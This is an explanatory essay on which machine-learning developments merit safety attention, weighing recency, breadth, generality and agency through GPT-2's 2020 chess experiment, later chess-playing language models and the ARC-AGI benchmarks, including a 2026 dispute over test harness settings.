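# Which machine-learning developments deserve safety attention: recency, breadth of competence, generality and agency as criteria

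## The question, the four criteria and the terms they rest on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data, without a programmer writing the rules. Most AI systems now in wide use were built this way, and the field produces more new results than anyone can read. Some of these results matter for safety, either because a system can do damage or because its success indicates what later systems will do. People who forecast AI, study its risks or regulate it therefore have to choose which developments to examine closely.

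Four criteria often come up in arguments about which machine-learning developments deserve safety attention: whether a development is new, whether it does many things well after modest training, whether it generalises across roughly the range that humans do, and whether it behaves like an agent. A 2020 forum exchange about GPT-2, an early language model, covered all four.

The volume of AI research makes it necessary to choose which developments to examine. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), puts the number of AI publications in 2024 at about 258,000, or roughly 700 a day, up from about 102,000 in 2013. Peer review filters some of this work, but it is under strain. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 21,575 valid papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. Some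 authors asked to be allowed to answer objections raised late in the process. The chairs replied in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that doing this fairly would add weeks to a timetable that had no room for them. ICLR (2026), another large conference, reported 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four reviews per reviewer.

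Reading papers would not be enough anyway. Universities and other academic bodies wrote 68% of the 2024 publications, but of the 95 "notable" models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, one came from academia alone and 87 from industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiles that list by hand, looking for advances on the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. A small team could work through 95 models, but Epoch's criteria measure importance to the field, so the list can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Outside the list, uploads of models to Hugging Face, a public repository, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025.

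Governments that act before the evidence is in may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their report also shows how attention is rationed in practice. Even with more than 100 experts contributing, they made its scope narrower than the previous year's. It covers general-purpose AI and risks that arise at the frontier of capability, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In effect, they applied two of the four criteria, breadth and closeness to the state of the art.

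### Some basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction, a label or a paragraph of text. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output for each input, and the largest models have around a trillion. During training, the model works through examples and an algorithm sets the parameters by adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

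Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, using a smaller set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images, to make it better at a particular task. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions or answers and receives a reward for the good ones, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and can then continue, translate or summarise text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Benchmark scores can mislead when the questions have leaked into the training data, because a model may then score well on questions it was trained on.

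The distinction between a model and a system also matters for agency. A model is a component of a system, which is the product that developers build around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to models such as GPT-5.

### Recency, in three senses

Recency is how new a development is. OpenClaw, open-source agent software that spread very quickly in early 2026, meets this criterion, while AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, does not. "New" can refer to the age of the technique, the age of the trained model, or how close the model is to the best in existence. These measures give much the same answer for OpenClaw and AlexNet, but they often differ for other developments.

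Suppose that last week a small company fine-tuned an existing model on the outputs of a much stronger one and published the result as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and nobody can recall them. The model is a week old, but its design, the transformer, dates from 2017. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates from common benchmarks that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models (the frontier), depending on the capability. Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, cannot directly push the frontier forward because the stronger model must already exist.

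So the same release is brand new, nine years old or some months behind, depending on how one measures recency. Anyone who argues that safety attention should go to recent work has to specify which measure counts. Someone watching for the next jump in capability could ignore this model, but someone worried about who holds capable models could not. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have distilled highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, and that distillation speeds the spread of advanced capabilities, even those of models whose developers keep the parameters private.

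### Breadth, generality and agency

Breadth of competence is the number and variety of tasks that a system does well, considered together with the training each task needed. A program that only plays chess does not meet this criterion, however well it plays. The standard example of a system that does is Gato, a network from DeepMind. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how the same network, with the same parameters, played Atari video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 distinct tasks.

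The clause about training matters because enough effort can add almost any task to the list of what a system can do. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a controller for robot arms that researchers trained on 240 tasks and then fine-tuned on 13 more, using between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations for each new task. A few hundred demonstrations is a modest number, but the earlier training was extensive, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to count it as part of the effort needed to learn the 13 new tasks. Outsiders can hardly estimate the total effort for the largest commercial models, because several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the size of the training data or how long training took.

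Generality is the ability to handle tasks that a system was not prepared for, across a range approaching that of humans. Gato's performance on 604 tasks is not evidence of generality, because it was trained on those tasks. A program that ranks web search results clearly lacks it. Leading language systems such as GPT-5 come much closer, because they often give usable answers to requests that no developer anticipated. How close they come is disputed. Bengio and colleagues call these systems' abilities "jagged", since in early 2026 the systems could answer expert questions in mathematics but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

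*Kinetix* (2024) illustrates how breadth and generality differ, and where they are hard to distinguish. It reports on an agent that trained for five billion steps on randomly generated physics puzzles and was then tested on puzzles withheld from training. The agent at first failed two of these, which were hard versions of the classic hopping and walking tasks for simulated robots. After limited fine-tuning it could do both, while an agent trained from scratch could not do so consistently. On another puzzle, the pretrained agent learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch.

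The first attempt tests generality, and the agent failed it on those two puzzles. Its quick learning afterwards fits the breadth criterion, which allows for modest training, though one could argue that generality is mostly the ability to learn fast. ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests, measures something close to this. All the puzzles used the same simulated physics, so they covered a much narrower range of tasks than humans can do.

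The field's vocabulary makes breadth and generality easy to confuse. "General-purpose AI" usually refers to breadth. Bengio and colleagues apply the label to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt such models to related problems like finding where a small molecule will bind. A 2022 proposal by Moës, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reprints, would have counted as general-purpose any system that can foreseeably do, say, more than ten tasks from an official EU list "with minimal recalibration". Moës thought this test would be easy to introduce but full of loopholes. Because it only counts listed tasks, a system could pass it without being able to handle a task that isn't on the list.

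Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own sequences of actions with little outside direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, meets the criterion because a user states what the software should do, and the system edits files, runs programs and responds to errors. AlphaFold 3 does not meet it, because it returns a structure for the molecules described to it and a scientist decides what happens next. Casper and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier generative AI on the grounds that agents "can act", directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

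Researchers in reinforcement learning use "agent" for any program that chooses actions, including one that only plays a single video game, so the word in a paper's title doesn't show how much agency a system has in the fuller sense. Agency also often belongs to the system more than to the model. Developers can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, without changing its parameters, by adding software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop for planning. A judgement of a model's agency made on the day of its release can therefore be out of date within weeks. Agency comes in degrees, and one component of it, autonomy, concerns only how far the system acts without human direction or approval.

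### Two reasons to pay attention

A development can deserve attention as forecasting evidence, because it changes what one should expect of later systems, or as a present hazard, because the system itself can cause serious harm now. Arguments about the four criteria often go wrong because one side has the first reason in mind and the other has the second.

Gato, a network that could caption pictures and stack blocks, posed little danger, but it was evidence about what later systems might do. It made it harder to maintain that controlling a robot arm and holding a conversation need separate designs, which had been a reasonable view before such a system existed. A weak but broad prototype can therefore be harmless today and still be strong evidence about the future. The evidence can also be weak, because mediocre results on hundreds of tasks may mean either that an approach is promising or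 that it won't lead to much. A single system can't settle which, but a trend across several systems helps.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) identified transformer language models as a plausible path to economy-wide change. These models could handle new language tasks after seeing only a few examples, and an analysis of their performance against size and data found steady improvement "with no plateau in sight". Most leading general-purpose models are now transformers, so they were a good place to look.

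A development can also score low on these criteria and still deserve attention. Image tools that produce fake nude pictures of actual people score close to zero on breadth, generality and agency, because they have one use and take no initiative, and the techniques behind them are not new. Yet Casper and colleagues list this abuse, along with cyberattacks, among the kinds of misuse that have grown precipitously. They describe the science of preventing it as comparatively mature and say that standards and adoption are holding prevention back. A forecaster would learn little from one more such tool, but a regulator would be wrong to ignore it for that reason.

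Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" imply that concern belongs mainly to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. They object that existing techniques could already change policing or war in practically irreversible ways if states used them more widely for surveillance or for swarms of armed drones. They compare electricity, which altered nearly every part of life, with nuclear weapons, which drastically altered a few domains. The comparison is apt as a warning, but it concerns how widely a technology's effects spread, not how many tasks a system can do. A system that can do only a few tasks might still affect nearly every part of life, and the reverse is also possible.

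A criterion can work well for forecasting and poorly for assessing present hazards, or the reverse. Closeness to the frontier is very useful for forecasting, since the best current model shows the minimum of what is possible. It is less useful for assessing present hazards, because a two-year-old open-weight model on thousands of private computers may be doing more damage than this month's record-holder behind a company's safeguards. Generality likewise seems valuable as a sign of what is coming but a poor filter for what is already dangerous. Agency is plausibly more useful for assessing present hazards, since a system that acts without waiting for approval can turn an error into damage before anyone notices.

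These are guesses until they are tested against actual developments. That requires establishing, for each case, how the development scored on the four criteria when it appeared and what happened afterwards. The outcome is harder to establish for developments that matter as evidence about the future than for those that are hazards. An attack or accident leaves a record within days, whereas a forecast based on a development may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then people tend to believe they expected the result. The most useful cases score high on one criterion and low on another, because when a system scores high on all four, we can't tell which criterion accounted for the outcome. Cases chosen this way are unusual, so they can reveal how a criterion fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

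## GPT-2 learns chess: does cheap training show promise?

The 2020 exchange that raised all four criteria began with a chess game. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and trained only to predict how text continues. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. In December 2019 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2 could play chess. Gwern had already fine-tuned versions of it on poems and on folk tunes written as text. He passed the idea to Shawn Presser, a programmer he worked with, who had a chess-playing version running within a week. Alexander played against it and reported the result on his blog in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020).

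Presser fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on more than three million games between strong players. Each game was a line of text giving the result, the players' ratings and the moves in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". He said training took 24 hours on 140 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, or 3,360 TPU-hours. Gwern explains in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* that the model was too big for the pair's own graphics cards, so they used TPUs supplied by a research programme. This made the experiment cheap for Presser, even though it used a lot of machine time.

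A text predictor can play chess because the next piece of text in a game record is a move. Presser's program gave GPT-2 a header with high ratings and a win for the side GPT-2 was playing, followed by the moves so far. GPT-2 assigned a probability to each possible continuation, and the program picked a likely one as its move, then added the opponent's reply to the end of the text. This procedure doesn't include the rules of chess or a picture of the board.

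The openings were good because strong players repeat the same first moves in thousands of games, so the training text contained the right continuation many times. After about a dozen moves, most games reach a position that no earlier game contains. Presser's early versions produced an illegal move at about move 11, and a day's training pushed that to about move 14. He then added code that considered only legal moves. The program could then reach the endgame, but it still blundered from around move 13.

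Presser and Gwern suspected that GPT-2 was losing track of the position. A list of moves doesn't show where the pieces are, so to predict a legal move, the network has to work out the whole board from the list again each time, much like a person playing blindfold. If it misplaces one piece, it may choose a move that is legal on its reconstructed board but illegal on the real one. Gwern pointed out that even MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, receives the full position at every turn, and he suggested adding the position to the training text.

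The game against Alexander shows the other kind of failure. On move 13 the program put its queen on a square where Alexander's queen could take it without losing anything in return. A reader who analysed the game noted that a queen on that square often checks the white king. But in this game the king had castled, and White's queen stood in its place. The game had been close until then, and Alexander, who says he plays once every couple of years, won on move 26.

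### The exchange on LessWrong

On LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, a participant called George could not see why anyone was surprised. He argued that a network with 1.5 billion parameters has far more capacity than chess needs, since much smaller ones have learned the game, and that a large enough network can in principle learn anything put into a suitable format. He also objected that GPT-2 had learned slowly. He thought he could train the equivalent of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, in minutes on one graphics card, and that the result was worthless if GPT-2 took hours or days to reach a much lower standard.

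Another participant replied that people were instead worried about how soon something would be good at everything, given that GPT-2 seemed to be bad, but better than chance, at everything. The participant then asked whether George thought people should be afraid of, or excited about, only developments that were recent, broadly competent after reasonable training, general or "actually agent-like".

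On recency, George said that old ideas can return, as reinforcement learning did, but that the development with the most potential will probably be a newer one. He did not require breadth of competence, though he thought training time was an important way to compare approaches, because the time needed for a simple task is arguably the best available guide to the time needed for a harder one. He agreed that generality matters but found "agent-like" too vague. He objected that nobody had compared GPT-2's potential to generalise with that of other methods, such as automated searches for a good network design. He took its size and the difficulty of training it as signs that its potential was low.

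Neither of them had run an experiment, and the figure for Deep Blue was a passing estimate, so the exchange isn't evidence about GPT-2. It is useful because it puts the question clearly and because people still make George's two arguments about new models.

### Capacity and learning

George was right that GPT-2 had enough capacity for chess. But training won't necessarily find the parameters that would make a network play well. There are usually many ways to reduce errors on the training examples, including memorising common sequences.

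In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-2's successor, Gwern illustrates the problem with arithmetic. A network can store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space a general method of addition would need, and the memorised answers are quicker to learn. If the training data contain few sums, the network may get no further than memorising them. With enough varied sums, the table of answers becomes too large, and the general method becomes the simpler way to predict the data. Gwern also mentions video-game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had not seen. He acknowledges that his explanation of why scale has this effect is speculative. Even so, the examples show that a network with enough parameters to represent a general method will not necessarily learn it.

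Presser's experiment can't show whether skill at one task helps with another. GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of English before the chess games, but Presser didn't train an identical network on chess alone, so we can't tell whether the English helped. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, came closer to that comparison by training a network of the same family, with just 50 million parameters, only on game records. It reached a rating of about 1300, a moderate amateur level, after a day on four graphics cards. A simple classifier could identify what stood on 99.2% of the squares from the network's internal activity, so the network had in effect learned to keep track of the board from the moves alone.

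This result supports George on one point, since good amateur chess evidently did not need 1.5 billion parameters or any English. Perhaps only the network's design and training method carried over from language to chess. That is still interesting, but it is weaker than what Alexander suggested when he wondered how impressed to be that "the same AI" could write poems, compose music and play chess. A separately fine-tuned copy did each of these, whereas Gato did all its tasks with one set of parameters.

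### When is a general model cheaper?

George's argument about cost compares two programs on one task. A general model is expensive to train once, and the hope is that each further task then costs little, so the comparison should cover many tasks. Let P be the one-off cost of the general training, f the cost of fine-tuning the model for one task, and c the cost of building a specialist for one task, including the engineers' time. For n tasks the general model costs P + nf and the specialists cost nc. If c is greater than f, the general model is cheaper once

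n > P / (c − f).

If f equals or exceeds c, it is never cheaper, however many tasks there are.

With the invented figures P = 1,000,000, c = 500 and f = 20, the general model requires less total training than separate specialists after about 2,080 tasks. If fine-tuning required 450 per task, that number would rise to 20,000. For a single task such as chess, the specialist needs far less training, however promising the general model is. Ranking methods by training time on one simple task, as George proposed, therefore favours programs built for that task.

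His estimate of c was also too low. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) notes that Deep Blue evaluated positions with a complex hand-written formula. Most of its cost was therefore in expert labour, and very little was in training. By 2020 anyone could copy that kind of work for free, because programmers had been working on chess for seventy years. Most tasks haven't had that attention, so their cost has to include the engineers' time.

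George still has good objections to the formula. It assumes that the general model does each task as well as a specialist would, and GPT-2 did not. It also omits the cost of running the model. A large general model costs more per use than a small specialist, and for a task that people repeat millions of times, the difference can exceed everything saved on training. The result also depends on how many tasks GPT-2 or its successors would turn out to handle, which nobody knew in January 2020. George was reasonable to demand comparative evidence, but he lacked grounds for concluding that GPT-2 had little potential.

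### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), in *The Chess Transformer*, soon repeated Presser's experiment with a smaller GPT-2 (774 million parameters) and 2.8 million games, and got much the same result. A training run took 8 to 10 hours. The games the model produced included recognisable openings, and the player with the higher rating in the header won about 71% of them, so the model had learned a link between ratings and results. About 10% of its moves were illegal, and a chess library had to filter them out in live play. It played well early on and less well later. Noever and colleagues left open whether the play was any good and did not rate the model against outside opponents.

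The more important development came in May 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The researchers tested whether a model of that size could pick up a task without fine-tuning, with its parameters left unchanged. In the "few-shot" condition, they put a description of the task and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, the text the model is asked to continue. Two other conditions allowed one example or none. Few-shot performance improved greatly with model size.

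This pushed f towards zero. Because f was already small, that alone lowers the threshold in the example above only from about 2,080 tasks to 2,000. Meanwhile, P went up. Gwern puts the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, and with P = 5,000,000 and c = 500, a general model needs 10,000 tasks to pay for itself. The number of tasks probably changed most. Fine-tuning requires data, hardware and expertise. When people only have to describe a task in a sentence or two, they can use the model for jobs that nobody would have paid to fine-tune it for, so 10,000 tasks is no longer a large number.

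This shift was hard to see in the usual measurements. Gwern remarks that no one would have predicted what GPT-3 could do from scores on standard language benchmarks, although someone who already thought few-shot learning was important might have predicted it from the few-shot results. He was also surprised that the gains from size continued so far.

### How language models play now

No general language model played chess well until September 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected it to an online chess site and found that it played roughly like a skilled human. It made no illegal moves in several thousand, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making one.

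The model was still imitating game records, not trying to win. When Carlini started a game with a joke opening in which White moves the king out on move two, it replied with the same terrible move, presumably because opponents tend to return the joke. He also gave it puzzle positions with a made-up but legal history of absurd moves leading to the same board, and it solved only about half as many as usual. He suggested that the strange history either disrupted its record of the board or made the game look like one between weak players, whose next move would also be weak. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* offers some support for the second explanation. When a chess network of the kind Karvonen trained received games that began with random moves, a classifier reading its internal activity labelled 99.4% of the players as low-skilled. The same effect may have hurt GPT-2 against Alexander,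 whose own moves were often poor.

Performance also depended heavily on how people asked. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that a blogger called Dynomight found most language models terrible at chess, with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the exception. Dynomight theorized that a model that simply continues a text handles a game record naturally, and that turning the same task into a chat makes the moves much worse. So a single poor game can reflect the format of the request as much as the model's ability.

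Meanwhile, models trained specifically for chess on GPT-2's type of network, the transformer, became very strong. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on ten million games in which Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had scored the legal moves. Ordinary engines look ahead through many possible continuations before moving. The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 without this search, in fast games against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. This shows that a transformer can learn excellent chess from suitable data. It is weak evidence about transfer from language, because the model was trained only on chess and learned from an existing engine's scores.

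The general models remained well behind. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Only "reasoning" models, which their developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, scored above 50%. The 29 other models in the main comparison won an average of 0.7% of their games. They were rarely checkmated, but they lost 72% of their games by breaking the rules of the exchange, for instance by failing to name a valid move in the allowed number of attempts. The best model the team rated against a real engine, OpenAI's o3 at its low setting, had a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average chess.com player.

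In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues report much better results, with estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratings are on the Lichess scale and the earlier rating of 758 is on another, so the difference between them does not measure progress, though they do indicate that the newer models have greatly improved. Bhaskar and colleagues' own program, QUEEN, reaches 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730. It joins a small language model to an existing chess network and has about 4 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as they attribute to the leading general models. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 2697 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 2201.

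Some old weaknesses persisted at least until 2025. *ChessQA* (2025) mentions tests in which language models failed to work out the board from a long list of moves, the same difficulty that Presser suspected. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position with a white pawn on the first rank, where no white pawn can be. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave it a numerical evaluation, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it. Stockfish evaluated the position too, which weakens this as evidence of poor understanding.

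George has been right about chess itself for nearly seven years. A program built for the game beats a much larger general model. But nobody designed the general models for chess, and they also write software and answer questions in medicine and law. Someone who followed only the chess results would have learned very little about these other abilities.

### What the criteria would have said in January 2020

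GPT-2 would have counted as recent on two of the three measures of recency. Its largest version had been public for only a few months, and its design dated from 2017 or 2018, depending on whether one counts from the transformer or from OpenAI's first GPT. It did worse on the third measure, closeness to the frontier, at least in size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists models from 2019 with 8 billion and 11 billion parameters, and someone who watched only the frontier would have looked at those first. Recency could have put GPT-2 on a list of systems to examine, but it could not have singled GPT-2 out because a great many systems were equally new.

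Using agency as a criterion would have excluded the chess-playing GPT-2 from safety attention. GPT-2 continued a text, and Presser's code turned the continuations into moves. The combination was an agent in the loose sense common in reinforcement learning, but not in the fuller sense, because it pursued no goal, including winning. This tends to support George's complaint that the word is vague. A forecaster who ranked systems by agency in 2020 would have put game-playing programs such as AlphaGo far above GPT-2, and would have neglected the kind of model that Claude Code and similar agents now run on.

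Whether GPT-2 meets the breadth criterion depends on how strictly one reads the word "well". GPT-2 could be adapted to poems, tunes and chess with days of training, which was unusual, but it played chess poorly, so it fails on a strict reading. A looser reading, which counts weak performance on very different tasks as a sign of promise, would have correctly flagged GPT-2, but also many prototypes that came to nothing.

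GPT-2 would have scored low on generality, but not zero, because it could already attempt several language tasks without any change to its parameters, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Readers at the time disagreed about how general it was. In *Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader was fairly sure that it couldn't even sort four small numbers, and a later reply pointed to GPT-3's arithmetic. Alexander made a similar mistake about poetry. In Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry*, he recalls thinking that GPT-2's failure at rhyme and metre was a fundamental limit, until Gwern retrained it on more poems and the limit disappeared.

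A low score for generality was accurate in January but a poor guide by May. Comparing models of different sizes gave better evidence. GPT-2's published results already showed larger versions doing better than smaller ones, and *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) gives this as OpenAI's reason for building GPT-3. Applying the four criteria to one system at one date leaves out such a trend. Presser's chess player was a single model of one size, so it could not have shown the trend either.

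## ARC-AGI: testing whether a system learns new tasks from few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system gains new skills, given the knowledge and experience it has. Researchers have long compared programs with people at single tasks such as chess, but Chollet argued that these comparisons don't measure intelligence, because skill at a task depends heavily on built-in knowledge and practice. With unlimited amounts of either, developers can make a program as skilled at a task as they like, and its performance won't show how well it would cope with anything new.

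His formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In simplified symbols, a system's score on one task is

S × G / (P + E).

S is the skill the system reaches. G is the generalisation difficulty, or how much the test requires beyond what the training material showed. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with (its priors), and E is the relevant experience it gained while learning. The system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks.

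Suppose two programs master a task, so S = 1, and that G = 1 and P = 10 for each. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equally, but here they score 1/20 and 1/1000, a fiftyfold difference. Practice usually lowers G as well, because fewer test questions are unfamiliar. If the questions closely resemble the training examples, G is near zero, and so is the score, even when every answer is right. George also treated long training as a bad sign in GPT-2, but he proposed judging by a single simple task.

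Nobody can calculate this formula for a real model, because no general method finds the shortest program and nobody knows how much of a language model's training was relevant to a given task. The formula also leaves out how much computation a system uses. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Safety researchers don't need to settle that question, since a system that quickly learns skills nobody planned for is worth watching under any definition of intelligence.

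### One puzzle and what it requires

Chollet's paper also introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe each puzzle as two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid.

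In a simple puzzle, the first pair might have a "before" grid that is black with the outline of a green square, and an "after" grid in which the inside of the square is yellow. The rule could be to fill any shape, fill only squares, or put a yellow patch in the middle of the grid. The second pair has two outlines near the edge, a closed L-shape and a rectangle with a gap in one side. Only the L-shape turns yellow inside, so the position doesn't matter, the shape need not be square, and the outline has to be closed. The test grid is larger and has five outlines, two of them with gaps. The solver must produce the whole "after" grid and get every cell right.

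Solving an ARC-AGI puzzle requires a notion of an object and of inside and outside, which nearly everyone has. Facts and vocabulary don't help. Each puzzle has its own rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and it comes with only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary training. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

ARC-AGI's design is a practical substitute for calculating the formula. Its puzzles give only a few examples, which keeps experience (E) small. They rely on simple concepts, which limits prior knowledge (P), and use new rules, which keeps generalization difficulty (G) high. The percentage of puzzles solved should therefore reflect learning efficiency, but only if the system has not already practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

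### From fixed puzzles to games

Scores rose slowly for years. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20%, and the best score in early 2024 was only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit usually called ARC Prize, ran its first competition in 2024, and the top entry reached 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reported that the benchmark had remained unbeaten for five months with a $600,000 grand prize on offer, and called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

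In the same month, December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, did very well on the benchmark without being bound by the competition's limits on computation. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost of its run at about $346,000 and argues that o3 was not a general intelligence. The foundation's statement may still have been true of cheap solutions.

ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 in March, saying that its puzzles exposed gaps that scaling alone does not close. Case and Danger list the main changes: the designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, calibrated the difficulty on human testers, and usually combined two or more rules in a puzzle. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. eWeek reported that the human panel averaged 60% at $17 per puzzle, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per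 puzzle. When the technical report came out in May 2025, ARC Prize said the top models scored below 5%.

By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize ran these tests on its "semi-private" set, which it does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers during a test.

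ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a sequence of actions. This adds a limited form of agency to the test, because the system chooses its own steps, but only within a closed game.

ARC Prize also changed the scoring. On each level, it divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns no extra credit. Thinking between actions doesn't count, so the score measures how much a system needs to interact with the game, and a model can make up for slow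 insight with a lot of computation.

ARC Prize's statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that each person solved them all. The Decoder describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, and OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. In September ARC Prize described the baseline as the median among players who completed a level, an easier standard to match. If ARC Prize did change the baseline, that explains part of the later rise in scores, but almost certainly only a small part.

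When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading model scored above 1%. The highest score The Decoder reported was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives Claude Opus 4.6 0.50%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on 3 September, depending on the software around it.

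### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In these games, it shows the model the current grid, passes the model's action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. ARC Prize used a plain harness so that it could compare models from different companies on equal terms.

In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness severely limited its model. After every action, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on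 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI said that ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex already used both settings.

The company was defending its own product, but Chollet largely accepted its point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings open to all of a company's customers, if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model keeps, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own compaction. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each level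 of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
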